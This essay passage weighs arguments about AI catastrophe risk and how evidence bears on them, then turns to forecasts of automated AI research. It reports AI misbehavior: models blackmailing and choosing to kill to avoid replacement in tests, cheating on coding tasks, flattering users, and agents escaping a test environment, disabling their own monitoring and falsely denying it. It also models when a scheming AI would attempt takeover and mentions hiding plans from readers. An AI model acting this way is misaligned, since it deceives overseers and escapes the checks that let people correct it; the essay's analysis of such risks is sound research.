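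According to the essay, the only known systems of the relevant kind are humans and some human organizations. Humans can steer the world toward their goals and deceive one another, and the most intelligent tend to be the best at both. Humans have also fought bitterly over small differences in values. Ruthenis expects an AI with similar abilities to pose similar dangers, and thinks anyone who expects otherwise should have to show why.

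The essay describes how developers might miss the change from one kind of system to the other. A researcher correctly concludes that present models are safe, then later makes a small design change that removes the limitation this conclusion rested on. The researcher goes on believing that the models are safe, mistakenly applying the earlier evidence to a different system.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to the phrase "nearly no data". He thought researchers could learn a significant amount from current AIs, probably more from careful experiments on models built to have particular faults than from watching ChatGPT.

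Greenblatt also questioned whether a powerful AI would necessarily be able to plot in secret. A language model does some of its thinking inside the network each time it produces a word, and some by writing out its reasoning. He gave about a 15 percent chance that AI could automate research and development while still needing to write down any serious planning. People might then be able to read its plans, unless it hid them in some kind of code. Another commenter thought the chance was much higher. A third replied that developers were not on course to make written reasoning a reliable record of what a model is thinking.

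Another commenter asked what mechanism humans and future AI systems are supposed to share. An analog computer can simulate a spring because similar equations govern both, but Ruthenis had identified no comparable mechanism that would make a future AI pursue goals as people do. The commenter added that one could equally generalize from the fact that humans tend to care about each other and have not destroyed the world. Ruthenis called this a weaker generalization and argued that developers should have to prove a more powerful system is safe before building it.

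That may be a sensible rule for developers, but it does not show what such a system would be like. Humans also provide much less evidence than their numbers suggest. Because they share one evolutionary history and one basic brain design, billions of people may amount to little more than one observation of how intelligence and ambition go together.

### The objection from gradual growth

Barnett and colleagues reject a sharp division between before and after. Besides Microsoft, they use the example of people genetically engineering each generation to be more intelligent than the last. This might eventually produce humans who could easily defeat everyone else, but people could correct problems in the many generations before that.

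Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, develops this objection by extending the dictator example to many generations of the co-worker. The first does an intern's work, later ones manage teams, and still later ones might run a town and then a province. For the danger to stay invisible, every generation would have to seem perfectly helpful and hide its intentions completely while still failing at other tasks. Barak finds this highly unlikely. He does not think developers will succeed by default, but if they fail, he expects a series of increasingly harmful failures, so that people will have "had many shots and missed them all".

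Barak's point about concealment is persuasive, because deceiving people sometimes is much easier than never making a mistake. The Microsoft example is less helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of "before" has two conditions, that the AI cannot kill everyone and that it cannot resist being changed. An AI in Microsoft's position would meet the first but perhaps not the second, since people could see its faults and still have trouble repairing them, especially if they had come to depend on it.

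Repairs might also remove only the signs of a problem. Barak mentioned a study in which he and others had already found that models have some propensity to act covertly. One of his co-authors disagreed with him about what would happen next. The co-author expected the rate of observed misbehavior to fall to zero by default, whether or not anyone had fixed the cause, because models would get better at recognizing tests and companies would train them against whatever misconduct they found. An optimist would expect the same fall, so observing it would not show who was right.

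In the same discussion, Greenblatt considered a case in which AIs above some level of ability can reliably hide their aims, but can take over only at a higher level. Researchers could then study only schemers below the first level, and their methods would have to work on all the others. The schemers they caught might be unrepresentative because they were bad at hiding. Those just below the first level would be better examples, but researchers would miss many of them and could not tell whether a treatment had cured an AI or merely made it more careful. Greenblatt called this case relatively pessimistic, but still thought researchers would probably be able to study the problem in advance, perhaps in a great hurry.

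Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, accepted that progress would be fairly continuous but thought it would be fast. He did not expect an AI to scheme against its developer, gain control of a data center or its managers' trust, and get caught before another AI succeeded at such a scheme. He thought such incidents, especially repeated ones, would give people several chances to learn how to control AIs that powerful. Barak thinks an alignment failure would cause serious harm well before an AI could take over. So they disagree about something people could observe before the threshold, though perhaps not long before it.

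An incident would be useful only if people responded well to it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to predict whether major alarming events will occur, but that humanity is not prepared to take full advantage of them. Barak also acknowledges that people might explain the failures away.

### The first moment at which an attempt would succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection about gradual growth with an analogy. They argue that if people tried to enslave young, unfriendly dragons, it would hardly matter how quickly the dragons grew, because once fully mature they would "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. The analogy shows how slow growth could fail to help, since the dragons lose nothing by waiting, but it gives no evidence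 that AI systems would be as patient or as united.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* uses the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one more and runs away if it leads to slightly more than one, though the underlying physics is the same. The supplement says that AI will probably cross some threshold of this kind and that sudden progress is likely, but that its argument only requires AI to keep improving until it surpasses people. *What if AI is developed only slowly* places the point of no return where any group of AIs could take the planet's resources for itself.

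The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what follows from the existence of such a point in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). A critical try need not be worrying in itself. If a new bottle of water contained a deadly poison, someone who sipped from it could not learn from the mistake, but the chance of poison is tiny. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first try, as they did with the moon landing after learning enough from safer missions and tests that resembled it. Carlsmith thinks the main worry about AI is that the safer tests may not resemble the dangerous case closely enough, which he treats as a separate claim from there being only one try.

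There may also be no exact moment when an AI becomes able to take over. Carlsmith notes that there might instead be a succession of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last. The amount of warning would depend on how a takeover could happen. An AI acting alone might give none. If success required many AIs to coordinate, people might discover their communications or cut them off. If AIs sought power independently, attempts that were further apart would give more warning. People would have much longer to recover and learn from one escape if the next came six months later rather than days later. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it.

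In a 2026 essay, Yudkowsky argues that having only one try is a separate issue from how fast events unfold. His example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built before the Second World War based on the lessons of the previous war. Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, which the French had expected to slow an invasion for at least three days and probably a week. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, so the invasion was gradual in a sense, but France could not rebuild its defenses between battalions.

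A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that this depends on how much longer it takes to build fortifications than to invade. Another described the problem as a race between how fast a system goes off course and how fast someone can correct it. On this account, gradual growth in AI helps if people can find faults and test repairs before the next, more dangerous system arrives, but helps very little if each repair takes longer than that.

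Even without an adversary, a project can fail on the first try. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Fuel and oxidizer had most likely leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test a probe in a vacuum on Earth, but they could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky argues that the engineers understood the conditions in space far better than anyone understands the inside of present AI systems.

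Yudkowsky does not say that people can learn nothing from weaker AI. Several commenters thought the real disagreement was whether they could learn enough. One cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had answered the 2022 list by arguing that people would be able to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Christiano had also complained that Yudkowsky often conflated having one critical try with being unable to learn from earlier ones. The 2026 essay clearly separates the two, but its historical examples cannot show how much learning will carry over from one AI system to another.

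### A jump in capability or a change in incentives

A change in incentives is enough for the pessimists' argument to hold, even without a sudden jump in capability, as long as the dangerous AIs are patient and good at hiding their aims.

A participant in Barak's discussion imagined an AI whose chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try once it believes the chance has reached 23 percent. Its power grows smoothly, but it behaves well for 22 days and attempts a takeover on day 23. If its developers could trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, it would try on day 18. The attempt would reveal its aims to them, but it would have an 18 percent chance of succeeding.

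How long an AI waits before trying to take over depends on what it expects to gain by waiting. Suppose it cares only about taking over, and that it will eventually have a 90 percent chance of success if its aims survive until then. Waiting gives it a 0.9s chance of success, where s is the probability that its aims survive, so it should try now only if its present chance is higher. When s is 0.9, it waits until its present chance exceeds 81 percent. When developers retrain or replace it so often that s is 0.1, it tries at just over 9 percent, and will probably fail where people can see it. Greenblatt raised the possibility that scheming AIs would be allies, each content for another to take over. That would make s high, because an AI that expected developers to replace it could leave the attempt to its successors.

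Even patient AIs might misjudge their chances. Barak pointed out that there will be many copies of each AI and several companies making them, so some are likely to try too early and get caught. If 50 systems each had an independent 5 percent chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one would make it would be 92 percent. But copies of the same model may all make the same judgment, and if the 50 systems always acted alike, the chance would be only 5 percent.

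These assumptions determine how reassuring an absence of failed attempts should be. Suppose Ann, whose risk estimate is 20 percent, thinks that people would catch a failed takeover attempt before 40 percent of catastrophes and would never catch one in a safe world. If AI reaches the danger threshold and nobody has caught one, her estimate falls to 13 percent. If she had expected such an attempt before 95 percent of catastrophes, it would fall to 1.2 percent. Ann and an optimist could therefore agree about everything they had seen, including that AI had improved gradually, and still learn very different amounts from the absence of failed attempts.

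A change in incentives cannot explain why an AI with nothing to hide would suddenly become dangerous. An AI that grows more capable gradually should show some early signs if the problem is that it will meet new situations or rethink its aims, because it will meet some of those situations and do some of that rethinking while it is still weak. Anyone who expects no useful signs from a sincere AI has to assume something closer to Soares's sharp left turn or Ruthenis's unnoticed change of design. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay thought one crux was how likely an alignment failure is to produce a schemer, because an AI that only cheats on its tasks or misapplies its training might fail in ways that people survive.

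## Why the same behavior fits opposite accounts of a model's motives

An AI's good behavior can be uninformative about its motives even if the AI isn't hiding them. Developers train chatbots to be friendly, and the training rewards friendly behavior whatever produces it. A model that cares about its users will therefore act much like a model with other drives that happen to earn the same rewards. The second model need not be planning a takeover or anything else.

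### Friendliness that comes from training

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI that is kind and an AI that only plays a kind character both "would act helpful in the typical case". They point out that a language model made to play a grizzled sea captain does not turn into one, and that a model that plays a cheerful assistant may likewise not be kind underneath. They offer role-playing as a simple alternative to the idea that an AI is whatever it sounds like, without insisting that it is all present models are doing, and they say nobody knows what produces the friendly behavior.

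Suppose 99 percent of models that acquire the intended aims in training seem friendly, and so do 90 percent of models that acquire other drives. Seeing a model that seems friendly then gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favor of the intended aims. Someone who thought the two outcomes equally likely would raise their probability of the intended aims from 50 percent to about 52 percent.

Further pleasant conversations reveal very little about a model's motives, because developers keep training until the rate of bad conversations is acceptable. If their standard is one in ten thousand, models will reach the public with roughly that rate whatever their motives, and a million pleasant conversations will be about as likely from a model with bad motives as from one with good motives. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes good test results even weaker evidence.

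A model's answers to questions about ethics have the same weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares note that chatbots readily say, when asked, that feeding a vulnerable person's delusions is harmful, yet some have done it hours into a conversation with such a person. A model might lose access to that knowledge in so long an exchange, or it might be pursuing something else, such as a particular kind of user satisfaction or an upbeat tone. They say they can only speculate about which. On either explanation, correct answers about right and wrong are a poor guide to what the model will do.

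Friendliness is still strong evidence against some views, such as the view that no amount of training could make a capable model pleasant to deal with. But it is consistent with both accounts of the model's motives.

With the same invented numbers, failures are much more informative than successes. The chance that a model stays unfriendly despite the training is 10 percent if it has other drives and 1 percent if it has the intended aims, so a failure favors other drives by a likelihood ratio of 10. This is a reason to look for unusual cases where the training failed, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

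### Six kinds of incident

Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident, nearly all from 2025:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed and left itself secret notes in tests.
- Nine of ten models, from several companies, chose to kill a person rather than accept an update, in a fictional scenario that Anthropic constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
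- Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drew some users into delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They argue that these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and quite unlike what one would expect if making AIs nice were easy. Barnett and colleagues find the behavior in every case recognizably human, and point out that Hitler was a real person and wildly antisemitic. They conclude that the incidents fit a theory of "human drives" better, and add that such behavior is rare.

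The two sides are comparing the alien-drives theory with different rivals, so both can be right. Suppose an incident had a 30 percent chance of happening if models have alien drives, 30 percent if they have human ones, and 3 percent if developers can easily make them nice. The incident would then be evidence for alien drives over easy niceness, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, by a factor of ten, but it would not be evidence for alien drives over human ones. Someone who started out thinking the three theories equally likely would end with about 5 percent on easy niceness and the rest split evenly between the other two.

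How well these numbers describe the real incidents depends on the details of each. ChatGPT's flattery is the easiest to explain. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* attributes it to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People like flattery, so a model trained to win their approval would probably learn to flatter. Barnett and colleagues believe that developers mostly get what they train for, and OpenAI did train the model to win approval. Pessimists believe that training instills drives nobody intended, and nobody at OpenAI intended the model to flatter. Given that training signal, both accounts made flattery fairly probable, so it hardly distinguishes them. The aftermath is also ambiguous. OpenAI withdrew the update, as an optimist would expect, but according to the essay, the model still seems to have contributed to many of the later cases of delusion.

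Cheating was even more predictable. A reader who commented on a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues traced it back to a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded the program for riding toward a target but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to go back and forth along one straight section. The reader argued that pessimists deserve no special credit for expecting AI to exploit badly designed rewards, since researchers had known about the problem for years. Cheating is also no evidence of alien drives in particular, since the bicycle program cheated without having anything one could sensibly call a drive of any kind.

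Grok's antisemitism is harder to assess because it resembled human antisemitism but did not arise the way a person's would. The commenter S.K., responding to Barnett and colleagues' essay, attributes the episode to a change in Grok's standing instructions, which allegedly included not shying away from politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. S.K. argues that almost no ordinary person would respond to such an instruction by playing a Nazi. Grok's response was very improbable under the theory if "human drives" means that a model resembles one fairly stable person. It was much less surprising if the term means that a model has learned to imitate all sorts of people and can switch between them, but such a model would also be much less reassuring than a normal human being.

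The theory of alien drives did not predict Grok's behavior in any detail either. It implies only that models will do strange things under unusual conditions, and thousands of other behaviors would have fit it equally well. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the episode to make a more modest point, that developers tinker with their AIs and get results they did not want. The episode is good evidence for that, because a company that could reliably control its model's character would not have released one that behaved this way.

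Anthropic reported, in a passage that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, that Claude Opus 4 generally preferred ethical means of preserving itself. In the blackmail tests, it sometimes resorted to blackmail when the testers left it no ethical means and instructed it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. A pessimist would expect this, because an AI can rarely achieve its goals, whatever they are, once it has been replaced. But a model might also do this because it had learned from human writing how threatened characters behave, or because it took the scenario for a story and supplied the obvious next scene. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for such explanations when they write that the models in the killing scenario "showed (or at least acted out)" a willingness to kill.

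Nine of ten models made the same choice, which shows that the problem was not one company's mistake. The result also complicates the comparison with humans, since presumably fewer than nine in ten office workers would kill someone to avoid being replaced. But the models learned from much of the same text and their developers used similar methods, so the nine results are far from independent.

Barnett and colleagues are right that rarity matters. If a model did something appalling in one conversation in a million and held ten million conversations a day, it would do so ten times a day. Journalists and researchers would soon have a long list of incidents, whichever theory was true. To compare the theories, we would need to know how often the behavior occurs and how often each theory predicts it should, and neither side has stated such a rate.

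The pessimists answer that rare behavior may not stay rare. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, they argue that odd behavior at the fringes is likely to become common when conditions change, much as people now eat very differently from their distant ancestors. For this reason they are also interested in "jailbreaks", inputs that people design to make a model ignore its rules. Barnett and colleagues object that there is no reason to expect a superintelligent AI to operate in a world where opponents choose its inputs. This is a good objection to the evidence from jailbreaks, but it does not apply to Grok because, as S.K. notes, the instruction came from the company that made it.

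The best evidence that models have alien minds may be outside the list of six. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention that conversations between models can turn into very strange gibberish, and that GPT-5 wrote terrible prose that other models judged delightful. S.K. adds GPT-4o's preoccupation with spirals. These behaviors have no obvious counterpart among human failings. They are also mostly harmless, so they are better evidence that models are strange than that models are dangerous.

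### OpenAI's disclosures in 2026

The misbehavior of 2025 happened mostly in conversations and constructed tests. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *OpenAI offers straight-laced postmortem* quotes OpenAI calling this a "warning shot" for itself and the world. OpenAI named four contributing patterns, including reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task) and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible.

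OpenAI then set up a page for reporting such cases. In September it published its first six reports under a new framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the page had 19 cases, most from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The agents generally did things that nobody had authorized and that their developers would not have wanted. In some cases an agent questioned in its written reasoning whether a step was permissible or ethical, and then took it.

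That reasoning may reflect real scruples that gave way under pressure, or ethical language that had little influence on conduct. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes how training could turn the first into the second. A model whose thoughts are generally well aligned can learn to bend them to reach its goal if developers train it hard enough on very difficult objectives, much as people rationalize.

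Pachocki also reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident kept to one limit from their training, not trying to manipulate people, but broke others. An optimist can say that training worked where OpenAI applied it thoroughly, while a pessimist can say that the agents learned a particular prohibition but not the principle behind it. Pachocki's view is close to the pessimist's. He calls this kind of training effective in the average case but potentially brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered.

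The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, sees reason to believe that OpenAI's training rewarded successful cheating. When an automated grader misses a cheat, it rewards the cheating, which makes similar cheating more likely. On this explanation too, the training produced the behavior it rewarded. An optimist will conclude that OpenAI needs better graders, and the company says it has improved them. A pessimist will reply that developers who cannot tell what they are rewarding will not be able to choose an AI's aims. They disagree about how fixable the problem is, and the incidents provide little evidence about that.

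An earlier case divided observers in much the same way. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that a model built for very long tasks had misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways its existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, designed new tests based on what it had seen, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. It took this as support for releasing systems gradually and learning from use. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz saw a classic alignment failure and an early case of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means, such as escaping restrictions. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the case warranted careful measurement and monitoring rather than alarm. The report was consistent with both the pessimists' expectation that such faults would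 appear and the optimists' expectation that they would be repaired.

On October 20 OpenAI described two cases that seem more directly relevant to the pessimists' fears, because the agents had weakened systems meant to catch misbehavior. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had not weakened them. OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too determined to finish the job and did not object to being monitored. But the company did not think it had a satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring,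 and had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off.

Most of what OpenAI reported is about equally likely whether the agent was over-persistent or trying to avoid monitoring. In each case an instruction gave the agent some excuse for what it did. An over-persistent agent would misread such an instruction as permission, and an agent trying to avoid monitoring might well wait for one. The false denial is more informative, because an agent that believed it had permission had less reason to lie, but models often misreport their work even when they have nothing to hide. Suppose the chance of a false denial was 60 percent if the agent was avoiding monitoring and 20 percent if it was over-persistent. Someone who had thought avoidance 5 percent likely would now think it about 14 percent likely, and someone who started at 50 percent would move to 75.

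A different test could better distinguish over-persistence from evasion. If testers put a monitor where it did not interfere with the task and no instruction applied to it, an over-persistent agent would have no reason to remove it, but an evasive one would. If agents often removed the monitor, that would be strong evidence against the benign explanation. If they left it alone, that would be weaker evidence for the benign explanation, since a sufficiently careful evasive agent would also leave it alone. OpenAI says it is developing tests of whether models tend to evade monitoring.

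The total of 19 depends as much on OpenAI's monitoring and openness as on its models. The company learned of many of the cases only months after they happened, and a company that never looked would have had none to publish. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that Claude appears in their own list more than any other model because Anthropic was the only company setting up the relevant tests.

### The coworker with cookies

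Barnett and colleagues think the way pessimists treat friendly behavior would justify suspecting anyone of anything. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be generous or could be plotting to poison everyone. Without specific evidence that the coworker wants to kill people, a poisoning plot is implausible, even if one could argue that most possible goals that involve sharing cookies are not generous. Barnett and colleagues think the idea that present AIs are hiding malicious motives is implausible for the same reason.

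This argument about coworkers is sound, but the cookies add nothing to it. A generous coworker might bring cookies one day in twenty, whereas a poisoner would certainly bring them on the day of the poisoning. The cookies therefore favor poisoning by a factor of 20. People rightly eat them anyway because poisoners are so rare. If one coworker in ten million would poison the cookies, the chance that they are poisoned is still only about one in 500,000. So the analogy supports the claim that kind behavior can be nearly useless as evidence of kind motives. Barnett and colleagues' real claim is that hidden malice in an AI should have a very low prior, which is its probability before considering the behavior.

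That low prior for coworkers rests on long experience of people sharing food and seldom poisoning one another. People also know from their own motives roughly why someone would bring cookies. Pessimists answer that neither kind of knowledge extends to AI. Pachocki is not arguing their case, but he agrees on the general point. He writes that because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process, people cannot assume that it holds human principles by default or extends them to new situations as a human would.

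The coworker also chose to bring the cookies, whereas a chatbot is friendly after developers have trained it, in Yudkowsky and Soares's words, "over and over and over until it said that sort of thing". A closer comparison would be an office that fires everyone who does not bring cookies. Bringing cookies there would show little more than that an employee wanted to keep the job, but it would not suggest that the employee was a poisoner. Training likewise makes an AI's friendliness weaker evidence of good motives without making it evidence of bad ones.

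The analogy is also weak because the poisoner already has a murderous plan. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory requires only that present AIs have drives that differ from what developers intended and would lead to terrible outcomes if the AIs became powerful enough. A closer analogy is a coworker who brings cookies because he enjoys praise. Such people are common, so the tiny prior for poisoners does not apply to them. They are also safe to work with, and the disagreement is about what would happen if one of them acquired unlimited power.

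### How much depends on the prior

Pessimists need a substantial prior for drives that would become dangerous, and Yudkowsky and Soares support theirs partly by counting. They argue that many possible goals could make an AI enjoy playing a nice character, and that most of them would lead to disaster if the AI pursued them hard enough. The cookie analogy is a good answer, because we can't tell how common each motive for an action is from the number of conceivable motives. Training might produce the few harmless ones far more often than the rest. To get from the count to a probability, pessimists need some account of what training tends to produce. They try to provide one with their analogy to evolution, as optimists do with their comparison to raising a child.

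Whether the drives are human or alien matters less than one might think from the argument over the six incidents. Another commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues called alien preferences a red herring, since a single superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would also be very dangerous. S.K. similarly argues that if AIs had exactly the drives of humans, aligning them might be no easier than preventing the Germans from embracing Nazism. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone willing to accept superintelligent humans should accept morally similar AIs, but this will reassure only people who trust superintelligent humans. Strange drives might also be harmless, since an AI might have very odd tastes and still reliably refuse to deceive or harm anyone. Carlsmith criticizes the argument that alien motives lead to catastrophe in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need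 to be?*

Suppose a pessimist and an optimist consider the hypothesis that present training leaves models with drives that would turn them against people once they had enough power. The pessimist gives it a 90 percent chance and the optimist 5 percent. If both thought the incidents of 2025 and 2026, taken together, were five times as likely if the hypothesis were true than if it were false, the pessimist would rise to 98 percent and the optimist to 21 percent. The optimist would have learned a good deal, but they would still disagree strongly, almost entirely because their initial estimates were so different.

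The optimist would need a likelihood ratio of 19 to reach 50 percent. Three independent pieces of evidence as strong as the false denial in the earlier example would be enough, since their combined ratio would be 27. The 19 published cases, however, come from one company, which trained its models by similar methods and rewarded persistence in many of them. If over-persistence explains one case, it probably explains most of the others, so the cases amount to far fewer than 19 independent pieces of evidence.

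The optimist might not accept the five-to-one ratio. Someone who thinks that faulty rewards explain the incidents, and that developers will correct the rewards, could put it close to 1. That judgment and the 5 percent prior come from the same belief about what training does to a model. An experiment that varied the training and measured the effect in unfamiliar situations would test this belief much more directly than another incident report from the same company.

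## Why fast and slow forecasts of AI progress fit the same evidence

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that new data might not reveal in advance whether AI progress will be fast or slow. This dispute should still be easier to settle than the one over motives, because people can measure how fast AI improves. The report draws on a day-and-a-half meeting in July 2025, where Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together AI researchers, officials and forecasters to discuss how far AI might automate AI research. They hoped to find indicators that would distinguish the possible outcomes. Participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress toward AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier.

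### Four models of how AI automates AI research

Participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four.

In the explosion model, AI at first does a small part of AI research and speeds it up by perhaps 20 percent. The resulting AI can do more of the work, so the speed-up grows to 10 times, then 100, then 1,000, and AI becomes far more capable than people. The fizzle model begins the same way, but the research yields too little to keep the process going, and AI's abilities level off.

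Whether AI progress accelerates or levels off depends on how large each improvement is compared with the last. Suppose each improvement leads to another one 1.2 times as large. After 20 rounds, the total gain is about 187 times the first improvement. If each is only 0.8 times as large as the last, the total after 20 rounds is about 4.9 times the first, and it can never exceed 5. But after two rounds the totals are 2.2 and 1.8, which might be too close to distinguish with a rough measure of progress.

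The Amdahl's law model takes its name from a rule in computer science about speeding up only part of a process. If AI does a share f of the work, and does it s times as fast as people, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If AI could do a fraction f of research work, it could speed up research by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f), even if it did its share instantly. If AI could do only half of the work, for example, research could at most double in speed. AI might learn to write the code and run the experiments but never to devise a research program, so progress would still be limited by how fast people could do that.

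In the expanding pie model, AI takes over one task after another, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. People therefore remain central to progress, even if it is very fast.

The models differ in what they imply for the later stages of automation:

| Model | Share of research that AI does | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Rises to nearly all of it | Keeps accelerating |
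| Fizzle | Keeps rising | Slows as AI's abilities level off |
| Amdahl's law | Stops at the tasks AI cannot do | Stops accelerating |
| Expanding pie | Stays limited as people take on new tasks | May keep accelerating |

Measuring both the share and the pace would eventually show which model is right. At first, though, both rise under all four models, so early measurements do little to distinguish them. A 20 percent speed-up could be the start of an explosion, but under Amdahl's law it could also come from AI doing a sixth of the work almost instantly.

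### How each group explains contrary evidence

Toner and colleagues found that people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress could both explain why evidence against their view was only temporary. Someone who expects slow progress might point out that AI models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, which seems to show that their intelligence is quite limited. Someone who expects fast progress can answer that the models only lack good software tools, and that their performance will jump once they have them.

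Evidence that seems to favor fast progress can also fit a slow forecast. Someone who expects fast progress might point to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do and argue that automating these will speed up automating the rest. A skeptic can answer that the automated tasks are unusually easy because people can clearly describe and grade them. If so, rapid progress on them would mean that AI reaches the tasks it cannot do sooner.

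Both answers are reasonable and lead to testable predictions. If poor tools are the only problem, AI should quickly get better at using computers once the tools improve. If AI is automating only the tasks that are easy to specify, progress should slow when those tasks run out. But we can't tell from either answer when the tools will improve or the tasks will run out. If nobody has seen a bottleneck so far, there may not be one, or AI may not have reached it yet.

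Later evidence also fits both forecasts. Naam found a gap of a factor of 33 to 41 between benchmark projections and companies' own data. If the length of messy tasks that AI can do also doubles every three to four months, that gap is a delay of only 15 to 21 months, so it supports the skeptics less strongly than it appears to. Measuring whether the delay is growing would be more informative. A constant delay would fit the fast-progress view, while a growing one would suggest that messy work is a different kind of problem.

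The workshop's participants also disagreed about what would follow if AI did automate AI research. Some thought it obvious that such an AI would be good at most other things. Others thought it would still need a lot of data from each new field, and that in many fields even the best experts have to learn by trial and error. In that case, Toner and colleagues note, governments could have time to respond, because AI companies might automate their own research well before their systems had large effects elsewhere. Evidence of fast progress inside a laboratory would therefore not settle how soon AI would become good at other kinds of work.

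### A failed search for disagreement

Three of the people at the workshop were Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, Sayash Kapoor, and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. They looked there for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and their failure to find any surprised them. Carlini then brought the two sides together and drafted the joint statement that appeared in Asterisk in November 2025. Its main predictions were:

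- By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
- Before strong AGI, AI will mostly serve as a tool and will not work alone for long periods. Automating parts of AI research will speed up the whole, but "not dramatically so".
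- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year the world will look much as it did in 2025, people will still do most jobs, and AI will not be able to independently discover new science.

The two sides agree less closely than this list suggests, because some of their agreement is only about what is possible. Suppose one side gives AI a 30 percent chance of still failing to book flights reliably in 2029, and the other gives it 80 percent. Both can agree that AI may still fail, since neither would be very surprised if it did. But success would favor the first side by a factor of 3.5. In fact, the *AI 2027* side expects such flaws to disappear, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer.

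The two sides also agreed on policies that make sense whichever of them is right. They want governments to require transparency from leading developers and build enough technical expertise to follow the industry. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and independent audits of AI systems during and after training. They oppose letting present AI systems control nuclear weapons, data centers, technology companies or government decisions on their own. They want governments to watch for secret, very rapid improvement in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such improvement would lead to superintelligence but agree that secrecy would make it dangerous.

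### The shared predictions a year later

Some of the predictions look right so far. In April 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues wrote in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that AI had saturated many prominent benchmarks in the previous two years. Leading models still do some ordinary work badly, as Hong's tests showed, and people still do most jobs.

The prediction that AI would not work alone for long now looks doubtful. Kapoor and colleagues recount that in January 2026, an engineer at the software company Cursor had hundreds of AI agents work on building a web browser for a week without interruption. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code. The browser could display simple websites but was far from finished. The next month, Carlini had Claude build a compiler, a program that turns code into a form computers can run. The compiler could compile the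 core of the Linux operating system.

The prediction about the pace of AI research depends on what counts as dramatic. Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's autumn report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, though Anthropic itself said only that it might do so imminently. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 times the old pace to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says this difference may arise because the benchmark scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because other companies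 tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

The clearest forecasting error concerns new science. By October 2026, AI had found major results in mathematics and computer science, more than two years before the date in the joint statement, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) lists proofs of the more general version of that hypothesis, and of problems of similar stature, among AI's recent results.

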